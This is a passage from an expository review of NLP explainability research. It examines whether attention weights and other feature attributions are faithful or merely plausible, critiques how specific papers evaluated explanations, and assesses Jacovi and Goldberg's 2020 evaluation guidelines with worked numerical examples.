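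Tutek and Šnajder repeated the adversarial training and decided they couldn't conclude much from it. The new classifier has to reproduce the original's mistakes as well as its correct answers, which may push it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention weights. Different weights would then seem harder to find than they are.

### The answer depends on the kind of explanation

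Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention is explanation depends on whether someone wants plausible explanations, faithful ones, or both. They pointed out that some authors use "explanation" for a plausible account of a decision that needn't be accurate, much as people invent reasonable stories about their own past behaviour. In that sense, a heat-map is an explanation if people find it convincing, which researchers can test by asking them, even if a different heat-map could produce the same output.

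Jain and Wallace hadn't asked anyone which heat-map was more convincing, and they didn't need to, because they had said they were interested in faithfulness. This is easy to miss because they called the alternative weights "equally plausible as explanations", meaning that the classifier's behaviour gives no reason to prefer the original ones. In the sense that Jacovi and Goldberg defined a year later, the two heat-maps aren't equally plausible, because most readers would find "waste" a much more convincing reason than "was".

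The titles of the two papers hardly conflict once the two meanings of "explanation" are separated. Researchers can still display attention because users find it sensible, without claiming anything about the mechanism. But anyone who says that a recurrent classifier labelled a review negative *because of* the shaded words needs evidence beyond the heat-map. Neither paper shows that attention is always unfaithful. Counter-examples refute only the claim that attention is faithful in general, and attention did much better in the diabetes cases and with the simpler encoders.

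### Measuring both properties on one model

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, measured faithfulness and plausibility in the same classifier. The classifier's task is to determine what one party in a sentence feels about another, or whether one helps or harms the other. For example, in "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", the relation is negative and the key word is "hurt".

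They trained the attention directly on human rationales, the words that annotators marked as the reason for each training sentence's label. For each sentence with such a relation, they built a target that spread the weight equally over the rationale and gave zero to all other words, then penalised the classifier for deviating from it. This made the classifier more accurate. On MPQA, a collection of news text, accuracy at identifying the type of sentiment rose from 62.4% to 68.7%.

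To test plausibility on MPQA, Zhong and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of heat maps, one from ordinary attention and one from rationale-trained attention. The workers judged how well each explained the sentiment. In about 700 comparisons, they preferred the rationale-trained attention 34.7% of the time and the ordinary attention 18.0% of the time. The rest were draws.

To test faithfulness, they replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and recorded how much the classifier's confidence fell. The most influential word was the one whose replacement caused the largest fall. Their first measure, "probes-needed", is the number of words a person would have to check, in descending order of attention weight, before reaching that word. The second, "mass-needed", is the total attention weight on the words ranked above it. Lower numbers are better on both.

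The text describes the position to find in probes-needed as that of the most influential word, but the formal definition takes it from the human rationale. The formula therefore measures whether attention agrees with the annotator, which is a test of plausibility. This appears to be a slip, because Zhong and colleagues report different numbers for the two versions on their other dataset, GFBF. The formula for mass-needed also seems to contain a mistake. It adds 1 to the total, so the result could never be below 1, but all the reported values are.

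On GFBF, which is about helping and harming, training on human rationales improved both properties:

| Attention on GFBF | Words checked to find the human rationale | Words checked to find the most influential word |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.00 | 8.46 |
| Trained on 100 rationales | 1.73 | 2.06 |
| Trained on all rationales | 1.55 | 2.02 |

(The last column covers only correct predictions. For wrong ones, the number fell from 8.71 to 2.68.)

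On MPQA, the workers preferred the rationale-trained attention, but finding the most influential word took an average of 16.98 checks. Mass-needed was 0.688, which Zhong and colleagues say is worse than the 0.5 they expect from a random baseline. They concluded that the attention was mostly plausible but poorly faithful.

"Worse than random" may be too harsh, because 0.5 is the right baseline only if attention is spread fairly evenly. Suppose one word in a 20-word sentence has a weight of 0.81 and the others have 0.01 each. If the most influential word were chosen at random, it would be one of the 19 low-weight words 95% of the time, and the 0.81 weight would rank above it. The average mass-needed would then be 0.77, so a score of 0.688 would be better than chance. Even so, a heat-map is a poor guide to the most influential word if it takes 17 checks to find it.

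Zhong and colleagues suspect that the human rationales caused the difference between the two datasets. The rationales average less than two words on GFBF but more than four on MPQA, where they often include words the classifier may not need, like "over" in "dissatisfaction over". The paper reports faithfulness on MPQA only for the rationale-trained attention, so it isn't clear whether the training made it more or less faithful. But the result shows that a classifier can become more accurate and its heat-maps more convincing without the heat-maps showing which word influenced it most.

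### Attention in transformers

All of these experiments used recurrent classifiers or simpler ones. Current language models are mostly transformers, which have many layers, each with several sets of attention weights, and each layer takes the results of the previous one as input. The standard version of BERT, a transformer from 2018, has 144 such sets, so there is no single heat-map to test, and anyone who wants to display one has to choose a set or combine several. Serrano and Smith warned that these forms of attention might behave differently from the ones they had tested.

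Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, compared five encoders, including BERT. They put a single attention layer on top of each one and deleted input words in order of their attention weight. With BERT, they had to delete an average of 59% of the words before the label changed, the most of the five, compared with 56% for an LSTM and 41% for a simple encoder that processes each word separately. Deleting only the top word changed BERT's label in 4.8% of cases, the lowest rate of the five. This fits the idea that attention is a worse guide to a model's predictions the more its encoder mixes information between words, though a BERT classifier might also just be harder to disrupt.

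Chrysostomou and Aletras then multiplied each attention weight by a learned score for the word that doesn't depend on its context. With BERT, the simplest version of this reduced the share of words they had to delete to change the label from 59% to 46%. When they ranked the words by attention weight times gradient, the share fell from 52% to 29%. But with the LSTM, deleting the word with the highest plain attention weight changed the label less often, in 4.8% of cases instead of 6.2%. The improvement was therefore more consistent for rankings that used gradients than for the weights people usually display. They tested only the added attention layer and left the attention inside BERT to future work.

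## Did evaluations judged by people confuse the two?

Jacovi and Goldberg claimed in 2020 that researchers often fail to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness when they evaluate explanations. In two footnotes, they name three papers that they say conflate the properties and four that don't name the property they measure. The footnotes give no details, so readers have to check the claim against the papers. It holds for one of the three, where researchers drew a conclusion about their model from ratings by people who knew nothing about the model. In the other two, researchers made a different mistake by using what people know or think instead of direct evidence about how a model works.

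The Iran classifier, which calls a film review negative because of the word "Iran", shows how the possible faults differ:

- **Measuring plausibility and claiming faithfulness.** Researchers ask readers which highlight is best. The readers choose "disappointed", and the researchers conclude that this word shows how the classifier works.
- **Not naming the property.** Researchers report that "disappointed" is a high-quality explanation. Nobody can tell whether they mean that it is convincing or that it is accurate.
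- **Using human knowledge in place of the model's reasoning.** Researchers don't ask anyone to judge a highlight, but they give a method a point whenever it picks a word that ought to matter, such as "disappointed".

### Ratings of a system that answers questions about pictures

Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, built a system that answers questions about pictures and explains each answer in a sentence, linking some of the words to objects in the picture. In one example, the question was "What kind of room is this?", the answer was "Living room" and the explanation was "there is a couch". They complained that an earlier system, PJ-X, wrote its explanations with a separate network trained on human explanations, so the explanations didn't reflect how it had reached its answers. Their own system steers the explanation towards objects that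 got high attention weights when it computed the answer.

Wu and Mooney asked crowd workers to rank explanations of 1,000 correct answers. For each answer, the workers saw one sentence from the new system, one from PJ-X and one written by a person. The new system's sentence tied with or beat the human one 55.4% of the time, compared with 45.1% for PJ-X. These figures measure how people judged the explanations, and Wu and Mooney reported them that way.

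Workers also rated how well the highlighted regions supported the answer and how well they matched the linked words. On both questions, over 75% of the ratings were positive. Wu and Mooney took this to indicate "good connections between visual explanations, textual explanations, and the VQA process", where the VQA (visual question answering) process is how the system finds its answer. The charge of conflation is correct here, because the workers had no information about that process. They could tell that a couch is a good reason to call a room a living room, but the system might have relied on the carpet.

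Wu and Mooney did know the difference between faithfulness and plausibility, though. They defined faithfulness much as Jacovi and Goldberg later did, and they tested it separately, without human judges. On average, 1.6 words per explanation were linked to an object, as were 81.7% of the nouns that resembled the name of an object category. They concluded that the explanations refer to objects the system uses.

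This test is weak because the links come from the attention weights of the component that writes the sentence, which are separate from those used for the answer. A noun gets a link if the component relied mainly on the picture for that word and gave one object enough weight. The count therefore shows that the component used information about objects when it wrote nouns, but not that the answer would have changed without the couch. Training did penalise differences between the two sets of weights, but that only helps if attention shows what the answer depended on, an assumption Jain and Wallace challenged a year later.

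Wu and Mooney added that penalty to make the explanations more faithful, but they measured its benefit by comparing the explanations with human-written ones. The penalty raised the BLEU-4 score, which measures overlap in short sequences of words, from 25.1 to 26.3. This shows that the explanations became more like what people write, but not that they became more faithful.

### Dividing credit in a model that people understand

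*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs. For each input, SHAP averages how much the output changes when that input is added, across every order in which the inputs could be added. These averages are Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind with three properties. The scores and a constant starting value add up to the model's output. An absent input gets a score of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, that input's score does not fall.

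They then compared SHAP with explanations from people. They assumed that good explanations "should be consistent with explanations from humans who understand that model". In one experiment, 52 online participants read about three men who earned money according to the best score any of them achieved. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so they earned $5, and the participants had to divide the credit. The Shapley values are easy to calculate:

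- The first man adds $5 if he comes before the second man and $1 if he comes after him, so he gets the average, $3.
- The second man adds $4 if he comes before the first man and nothing if he comes after him, so he gets $2.
- The third man never adds anything, so he gets nothing.

In the other experiment, 30 participants divided a sickness score between fever and cough. The score was 5 with one symptom but only 2 with both. Each symptom adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second, so each gets the average, 1. Lundberg and Lee found that SHAP agreed with people much better than LIME did in the sickness experiment, and much better than DeepLIFT, another method of scoring inputs, did in the money experiment. The comparison used the participants' most common answer, so it doesn't show how many of them gave that answer.

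This differs from an ordinary study of plausibility because the participants knew the model's whole rule. So Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that people can't judge faithfulness because they don't understand the model doesn't apply here.

Participants also already knew how the money was earned, so an explanation had nothing left to reveal. A participant who gives the first man all $5 disagrees with Lundberg and Lee only about how to share the credit. The experiments are therefore evidence that people find SHAP's way of sharing credit natural, but not that its scores are accurate for a neural network, where the practical versions of SHAP use approximations that may fail.

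Lundberg and Lee mostly claimed only that their result was consistent with human intuition, and they had a separate test with no human judges. In 20 images of the digit 8, they removed the pixels that each method selected for turning the 8 into a 3, then measured how far the network's output moved towards 3. They report that scores closer to Shapley values did better on this erasure test. It seems too strong to say that the paper confused faithfulness with plausibility. Their assumption about "good" explanations does make agreement with people a general standard, but they applied it only to models that people understood.

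### Labels and grammar as an answer key

Poerner, Schütze and Roth (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological prediction*, evaluated explanation methods without human judges. They considered having people mark the relevant words but decided against it, partly because of the cost and mainly because a good method "should not reflect what humans attend to, but what the task method attends to". Their example is a topic classifier trained on posts by David, who writes a lot about football and signs his name. A person wouldn't mark "David" as evidence of football, but an explanation method should be rewarded for highlighting the name if the classifier relies on it.

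To get an answer key without annotators, they made hybrid documents. They shuffled sentences from many texts, joined them ten at a time and ran a classifier on each mixture. If the classifier output "football", an explanation method scored a hit when its top word came from a post labeled "football". That word could be "David", so the test doesn't require the word to look sensible. With one recurrent network on newsgroup posts, a random word scored a hit 22% of the time, and the best method scored one 83% of the time.

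The answer key still depends on labels that describe the texts, not the classifier. Suppose a mixture contains "Iran" from a positive review and "disappointed" from a negative one, and the Iran classifier outputs "negative" because of "Iran". A faithful method that highlights "Iran" gets no point because the word came from a positive review, but an unfaithful method gets a point for highlighting "disappointed".

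In a later version of the paper, Poerner and colleagues acknowledged that the answer key is imperfect, for example because a positive review can contain negative passages. They argued that the scores are still valid for comparing methods. That would be true if the errors affected every method equally, but they may not. Suppose a classifier relies on a word from the expected source in 90 mixtures out of 100, and on a word from the wrong source in the other 10. A perfectly faithful method scores 90. A method that ignores the classifier and always picks a word that fits the label scores 100, so it ranks above the faithful method.

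Their other test used grammar. A network receives the start of a sentence, such as "the children with the telescope", and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. When the prediction is correct, the explanation should rank the subject, "children", highest. Poerner and colleagues also gave points for ranking any noun that matched the network's prediction highest, even if the prediction was wrong. If the network wrongly predicts a singular verb, an explanation earns the point by choosing "telescope". This scoring works for mistakes, where the correct answer may not show what the network did. It still assumes that the network relied on a noun, and they note that "few" is also a clue to a plural.

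Jacovi and Goldberg think gold labels bring human expectations into a faithfulness test, which is probably why they listed the paper by Poerner and colleagues. Their criticism of the labels is fair, but Poerner and colleagues clearly stated that they wanted explanations to reflect the model, so it is odd to accuse them of confusing that with convincing people.

### Papers that didn't name what they measured

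Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, asked ten people to outline the part they needed to recognise the object in each of 100 images. They also asked two electrical engineers and two physicians to highlight the words that a reader would need to recognise the topic of newsgroup posts about electronics and medicine. This resembles an erasure test, except that the annotators imagined how removing the words would affect a person.

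Mohseni and Ragan then used LIME to explain an image classifier and compared the results with the outlines. Precision, the share of LIME's highlighted area that people had also marked, was 0.39. Recall, the share of the area people had marked that LIME also highlighted, was 0.58. They said the low precision indicated "extraneous irrelevant regions" in LIME's explanations and hoped future methods would match people's judgments more closely.

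The people who drew the outlines judged the regions irrelevant, but the classifier may have used them. A faithful explanation of a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow would score badly on this benchmark, so the low precision doesn't show that LIME is inaccurate.

Mohseni and Ragan said they measured the "quality or human interpretability" of explanations. "Human interpretability" is close to plausibility, but "quality" is vague, and their stated goal was to help people understand the machine's reasoning, so the complaint about naming is fair. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) is more careful. It says that benchmarks like theirs can be valuable for judging whether explanations are meaningful to people, but cites work suggesting that models don't attend to the same parts of an image as people do.

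The complaint is less convincing for *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019). Domain experts decided whether a classifier's alerts were correct, with and without SHAP explanations. The explanations seemed to affect how the experts reached their decisions, but the classifier's confidence score was still a leading source of evidence, and the study found no significant difference in performance. Weerts and colleagues said they were studying whether SHAP is useful for this task, which is neither faithfulness nor plausibility, and even a perfectly faithful explanation might not have helped the experts.

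Jacovi and Goldberg's list also includes *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model* (Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues, 2018), on explanations of a text classifier, and *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016). Jacovi and Goldberg cite Arras and colleagues elsewhere as an example of an erasure test. Poerner and colleagues describe another of Arras and colleagues' tests, which represents each document as a sum of its words' embeddings, weighted by the explanation's scores, and checks how well a simple classifier works on the result. Neither test depends on whether people find an explanation convincing, so the only complaint here is that the paper doesn't name the standard it tests.

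### Training on human rationales

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, compared explanations from two classifiers of film reviews. Both give each sentence a weight and base the label on the weighted sum. One learned its weights with the help of human rationales and classified 90.0% of the test reviews correctly. The other used ordinary attention and classified 88.5% correctly.

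Strout and colleagues showed crowd workers two copies of each of the 166 reviews that both classifiers got right. Each copy highlighted a different classifier's three highest-weighted sentences, and the workers chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label. The workers also compared highlights from ordinary attention with three random sentences.

| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Equal |
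|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale-trained weights or ordinary attention | 43.47% | 20.48% | 36.14% |
| Ordinary attention or random sentences | 57.23% | 15.66% | 27.12% |

In the example reviews, ordinary attention tended to highlight sentences about the plot, while rationale-trained attention highlighted opinions, such as "the performances are absolutely breathtaking". Opinions are more convincing reasons for a label, but a classifier could still rely on the plot. Zhong and colleagues' results on MPQA show that workers can prefer rationale-trained weights even when these poorly reflect what influenced the classifier.

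Strout and colleagues accurately concluded that training on rationales improves explanations "as evaluated by human judges". They were less careful in describing their contribution as measuring how useful the explanations are for understanding a model's decision, because the workers judged whether sentences supported a label. Nobody tested whether the workers understood the classifier any better.

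Using only correct predictions also hid a possible difference. When both classifiers were wrong, the one trained on rationales tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while the one with ordinary attention highlighted more sentences that supported the correct label. Strout and colleagues said they had too few cases to draw a conclusion, and their accuracy figures imply about nine. They wondered whether an explanation should support the model's decision or question it. If faithfulness is the goal, it should do whichever reflects the reason for the decision.

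Jacovi and Goldberg cited this paper as an example of a separate component trained on human explanations to generate textual ones, but didn't accuse it of conflation. Their description is wrong, because the highlighted sentences come from weights that the classifier uses to compute its label. They were right that the evaluation doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

### How far the charge holds

| Paper | Claimed faithfulness from people's judgements? | Left the property unclear? | Used human knowledge in place of the model's reasoning? |
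|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Mooney | yes, from the ratings | no | no |
| Lundberg and Lee | no | no | yes, but for models people understood |
| Poerner and colleagues | no | no | yes, in labels and grammar |
| Mohseni and Ragan | partly, in faulting LIME | yes | yes |
| Weerts and colleagues | no | no | no |
| Strout and colleagues | no | partly | no |

Researchers who judged explanations against human knowledge had no direct record of a network's reasoning to use instead, which is the best defence of their method. If a classifier is accurate and its training data has few misleading patterns, it probably often uses the same words that people mark, so agreement with people is some evidence that an explanation is faithful. This evidence is weakest for flawed classifiers, where people most need an explanation.

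Human annotations can also catch mistakes that an automatic test misses. In the later version of their paper, Poerner and colleagues tried their methods on Mohseni and Ragan's annotated newsgroup posts. With a network that combines several neighbouring words at each step, the decomposition method found a correct word in 79% of the hybrid documents but only 36% of the annotated posts. Their own variant of LIME scored 87% and 84%. They suspect that decomposition often credits a neighbour of the right word. A hybrid document wouldn't reveal this, because the neighbour usually comes from the same sentence and so also counts as correct.

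Another defence is that most of these researchers wrote before the field had settled on its terms. This excuses them for not using those terms, but the distinction was already available. *Rationalization* (2017) describes a program that explains an agent's actions as a person might, and states that its explanations need not accurately reflect how the agent decides. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) reports two studies of how people perceive such explanations, and also states that they don't literally expose the system's inner workings. In both cases, the researchers didn't mistake these explanations for faithful ones.

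These are a few papers that critics picked out, so they don't show how common the faults were. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods at major AI and machine-learning conferences over seven years. Only one in five evaluated its method with users, and one in three relied entirely on anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples for readers to look at.

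Examples chosen by researchers may be a bigger problem than user studies. A reader who sees three sensible highlights and decides that the method works is also judging plausibility, but the researchers picked those examples and the reader can't tell how often the method does worse. Nauta and colleagues' figures don't show how many papers then claimed faithfulness.

The figures are also too early to show whether researchers changed their practice after Jacovi and Goldberg's criticism. The surveys by Lyu and colleagues in 2024 and Sun in 2026 distinguish the two properties, but they are better evidence about terminology than about how most researchers evaluate their methods.

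Some later work does name the property it measures. In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied whether free-text explanations from language models help people answer questions, a property they called human utility. They found that an explanation's similarity to a human-written one is a poor indicator of whether it helps. Comparisons with human explanations, like Wu and Mooney's BLEU-4 scores, may therefore be poor measures of usefulness as well as of faithfulness.

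## What do the 2020 guidelines ask of an evaluation?

To stop researchers from confusing the two properties, Jacovi and Goldberg proposed five guidelines for evaluating explanations:

1. State which property the evaluation measures.
2. Don't test faithfulness by asking people to judge an explanation's quality.
3. Don't test faithfulness against gold labels, the answers that human annotators consider correct.
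4. Don't trust a claim that a model is inherently interpretable until someone has tested it.
5. Don't infer faithfulness from how well users do a task with the help of explanations.

They justify each one in a few sentences. The guidelines mostly hold up, but some of the reasons for them don't.

### Naming the property

Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to say whether they are measuring faithfulness or plausibility and to choose an evaluation method to match. They ask the same of people who design explanation methods. This takes almost no effort, and it would have prevented Mohseni and Ragan's vague claim to measure "quality".

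Saying that an evaluation measures faithfulness doesn't help much, because two researchers can use the word and still measure different things. Lyu and colleagues found that researchers usually define faithfulness by whichever test they run, so results from different papers often can't be compared. They suggest adding to the guidelines that researchers should define faithfulness before they start, and state what their test assumes and what follows if the assumption is false.

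### Judgements of quality

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". For the same reason, they say, nobody can collect a set of correct explanations to use as an answer key.

This is true when people use explanations in practice, but not necessarily when researchers test them. Researchers can check an explanation method on a model whose reasoning they already know, just as people can check a thermometer in melting ice because they already know its temperature. Ribeiro and colleagues did something like this when they trained a classifier to recognise wolves by the snow in the photos.

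Lyu and colleagues repeat the guideline but also recommend tests where the correct explanation is already known. Researchers can use a model simple enough to read directly, such as a decision tree, or alter the data so that a model can only succeed by using a feature they planted. These tests don't break the guideline, since nobody has to judge whether an explanation looks good. However, an explanation method that works on a simple model may fail on a complicated one.

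The guideline also leaves room for studies in which people use an explanation to predict the model's output, because they aren't rating the explanation.

### Gold labels

An explanation method should work on a model's mistakes as well as on its correct outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg object to using gold labels in the evaluation because these labels reflect what people think the model *should* do. For example, the Iran classifier outputs "negative" for a review whose gold label is "positive". If researchers reward highlights that support the gold label, the highest-scoring highlight is "Interesting", which did not affect the output.

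Researchers can avoid this conflict by using only correct outputs, as Strout and colleagues did. But a classifier can be right for a bad reason, and this restriction also excludes the mistakes, which are often what people most want explained.

The guideline is too broad if it rules out every use of labels. In one kind of planted-feature test that Lyu and colleagues describe, researchers assign labels at random and then insert a word into each text that indicates its label. A model that does better than chance must have used that word. These labels don't reflect human opinion about the text, so the reason for avoiding gold labels doesn't apply.

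### Models that are supposed to explain themselves

Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to test models said to be inherently interpretable, the kind Rudin recommended, in the same way as post-hoc explanations. Their example is attention, which some researchers had considered inherently interpretable before the 2019 experiments.

Select-predict models are a harder case. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language-processing models, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) call these models "inherently faithful" and don't test their faithfulness. They reason that the second component receives only the selected words, so anyone can tell which words it used without an experiment.

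But the first component reads the whole text. Given the Iran review, it could pass on "disappointed" because the review contains "Iran", and the second component would then output "negative". The highlight would correctly show what the second component received, but not why the first component selected it. DeYoung and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume the two components are independent, but one of the models they evaluated trains both together, which rewards the first for selecting whatever helps the second get the label right.

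On film reviews, a version of this model that learned without human rationales scored 0.920 for its labels (F1, where 1 is perfect). Its highlights scored only 0.012 on a strict measure of overlap with human rationales and 0.322 on a more lenient one. These scores seem like a good reason to test whether the highlights are faithful, but they don't show that the highlights are unfaithful, because a faithful highlight can look odd.

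### The heat-map that helps without explaining

The last guideline concerns studies that measure how well people do a task with a model's help. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that shows a heat-map with each output. The heat-map shades random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong.

Suppose the model labels 100 reviews as positive or negative and gets 80 right, and the heat-maps shade punctuation only in the 20 it gets wrong. A user who accepts every label also gets 80 right. A user who notices the pattern and reverses the label whenever punctuation is shaded gets all 100. A user who instead rereads those 20 reviews and gets 12 of them right ends up with 92. The heat-maps help the last two users without showing which words the model used, so better performance is not evidence of faithfulness.

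A system that could do this perfectly would have to know when the model is wrong, so it could correct the output instead. Jacovi and Goldberg admit that the example is extreme, but they think the problem is realistic, claiming that *any* correlation between plausibility and the model's accuracy will improve users' performance.

That claim is false as stated. Suppose the model is still right on 80 reviews, and the explanations look sensible for 70% of the right outputs and 50% of the wrong ones:

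| Explanation | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks sensible | 56 | 10 | 66 |
| Looks odd | 24 | 10 | 34 |

The model is right on 85% of the reviews with sensible explanations and 71% of those with odd ones, so plausibility and accuracy are correlated here. Suppose a user accepts the output when the explanation looks sensible and answers alone when it looks odd. They get 56 right from the first group, so they need more than 24 of the other 34 (about 71%) to beat the 80 they would get by accepting everything. A user who is right on 60% of those 34 ends up with about 76, and one who always reverses the model's label ends up with 66.

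In general, the user has to do better alone than the model does on the cases that look odd. If the model's accuracy is *p*, and the explanations look sensible for a share *a* of right outputs and a share *b* of wrong ones, the user's accuracy on those cases must exceed

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)]

With the imaginary heat-map, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the threshold is zero and any user can gain. If *a* and *b* are equal, the threshold is *p*, or 80%. The correlation in the table lowers it only to 71%.

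*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines the value of information as how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with it than without it. By this definition, information has value only if it sometimes changes the best decision. For a user who would be right on 60% of the odd-looking cases, the best decision is to accept the model's output every time, so the explanations have no value. A real user who doesn't know this can do worse with the explanations than without them.

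Jacovi and Goldberg's claim is stronger if the user would otherwise ignore the model. Someone who gets 60 right alone would get about 76 by accepting the outputs with sensible explanations. But they would get 80 by accepting every output, so the benefit comes from relying on the model more, and an explanation can encourage that reliance without any correlation.

There is some evidence that this happens. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The workers were right 51.1% of the time on their own, 61.9% when they also saw the output of a classifier with 87% accuracy, and 72.5% when they saw that output with a heat-map. Workers who saw the output with randomly chosen words highlighted followed the classifier 73.4% of the time, compared with 78.7% for those who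 saw the real heat-map. Both rates were significantly higher than for workers who saw only the output.

Random highlights contain no information about whether the classifier is right. They still made people rely more on a classifier that was much more accurate than those people were, and in these experiments more reliance generally went with higher accuracy. So a correlation between plausibility and accuracy isn't sufficient to help users, and it may not be necessary. The case for the guideline is therefore stronger than the one Jacovi and Goldberg made.

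Some real explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) compared whether a language model's explanations were factual with whether its answers were correct. On AdvHotpot, a question-answering dataset, factuality and correctness matched 80.0% of the time, well above the model's accuracy. A reader who can check an explanation's facts could use the result to decide whether to trust the answer. The comparison doesn't show whether the explanations describe how the model reached its answers.

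### Is user performance what matters?

Guo and colleagues would object to the guideline because they think people should value an explanation for the decisions it improves. They list faithfulness among the abstract properties that researchers measure instead. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which providing an explanation did not significantly improve the decisions.

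They also prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has the model's input and output gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, because it contains no new information. If explanations help real people, it is because people can't extract everything from the input themselves. An explanation's effect on performance therefore depends on both the user and the explanation, which is another reason not to measure faithfulness by it.

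The disagreement may be smaller than it seems. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that measuring usefulness is important for some purposes, and in Guo and colleagues' framework the decision can be about the model itself. For example, a faithful explanation is useful to a defence lawyer deciding whether to argue that a risk score used race, precisely because it is faithful. The same explanation may not help a judge who only wants to predict reoffending.

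### An experiment with placebo explanations

If users do well with explanations, researchers need to know how well they would have done with meaningless ones. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested this with 796 online workers, using tables of data about Airbnb listings rather than text.

Each worker made ten choices between two models that predicted a listing's price per night. One was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The correct choice was the New York model, because it was more accurate on the test listings, which were all in New York. For each choice, workers saw both models' predictions and errors for one listing, along with bar charts of the features that supposedly mattered most, such as the number of bedrooms.

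Each worker saw only one type of chart. The placebo charts showed random importance scores. The ridge and lasso charts showed the weights of two kinds of linear model, so the explanation was the model itself. The last type showed SHAP scores for a different model. Some workers saw models with 19 features, and others saw models with eight more. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50%:

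| Models shown | Random charts | Ridge charts | Lasso charts | SHAP charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 features | 49.5 | 55.1 | 54.1 | 52.6 |
| Eight more features | 60.2 | 46.7 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Overall | 54.8 | 50.9 | 54.2 | 61.6 |

Overall, workers did slightly better with random charts than with the ridge models' real weights. Ranking these explanations by user performance would therefore put random numbers above a linear model's own weights.

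Random charts can't have helped anyone choose. Dinu and colleagues suggest that these workers picked the model with the smaller displayed error, although the instructions warned them not to rely on it. Doing so gives the correct answer for five of the ten listings with 19 features and six of the ten with more, which almost exactly matches the workers' 49.5% and 60.2%. They call this speculation and say it needs its own experiment. If it is right, SHAP's 61.6% is better compared with the placebo's 54.8% than with 50%.

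Even that comparison may make SHAP look better than it is, because the SHAP workers were choosing between models that differed more, which may have been easier. With the larger set of features, the New York model in the SHAP condition scored 0.65 on the test listings and the Los Angeles model 0.29. For ridge, the scores were 0.61 and 0.46. With 19 features, the two ridge models scored 0.448 and 0.440, so neither was much better than the other.

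The experiment is therefore poor evidence about which explanations are best, but it gives good reason to include a placebo group in studies of user performance. Without one, the researchers could have credited the charts for choices that workers based on the displayed errors.

### How researchers assess plausibility

Only the first guideline applies to plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg mention that human judgement measures plausibility, but don't specify whom to ask, what to ask or how to compare the answers. Researchers mostly measure plausibility with ratings, choices between two explanations, or agreement with human rationales.

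*QA-NatVer* (2023), which introduced a fact-checking system that explains its verdicts with short logical proofs, is an example of rating. Six people rated the plausibility of proofs for 20 claims on a five-point scale. The new system's proofs averaged 4.61 and an earlier system's 4.16. Nobody rated both systems' proofs of the same claim, so a rater's memory of one couldn't affect their rating of the other. *ZARA* (2023) instead had raters choose from four answers, ranging from "no" to "yes", and converted these to numbers. It used the ratings of 350 explanations to check an automatic plausibility score, and the human ratings generally rose with that score.

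Ratings are easy to collect but hard to compare, because people use scales differently and researchers word the question differently. They also rely on people saying whether an explanation is convincing. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) used a less direct design. People rated how plausible an answer to a question was, from "impossible" to "very likely", when shown the answer alone, with an argument for it, with an argument against it, or with both. The differences between these ratings measure how far an argument changes people's opinion of the answer. The arguments weren't explanations of a model, but researchers could use the same design to test such explanations, and it would fit the definition of plausibility as how convincing an explanation is.

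Asking people to choose between two explanations, as Strout and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues did, avoids the problem of scales, but people might find even the one they choose unconvincing. Adding random highlights to the comparison, as Strout and colleagues did, at least shows whether an explanation beats a very low standard.

Agreement with human rationales is the cheapest method, since researchers can reuse the annotations for every new explanation method. One common measure is Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

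κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of words on which two highlights agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose a person and a model each highlight 10 words in a 100-word text, and 5 of these are the same. They agree on 90 words, the 5 that both highlighted and the 85 that neither did, but we would expect them to agree on 82 by chance. So κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

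*A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) used κ to measure agreement between human rationales and the words that language models gave as their reasons. On two sets of English texts, κ was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. On a task where models had to mark evidence for or against a claim, it was at most 0.24.

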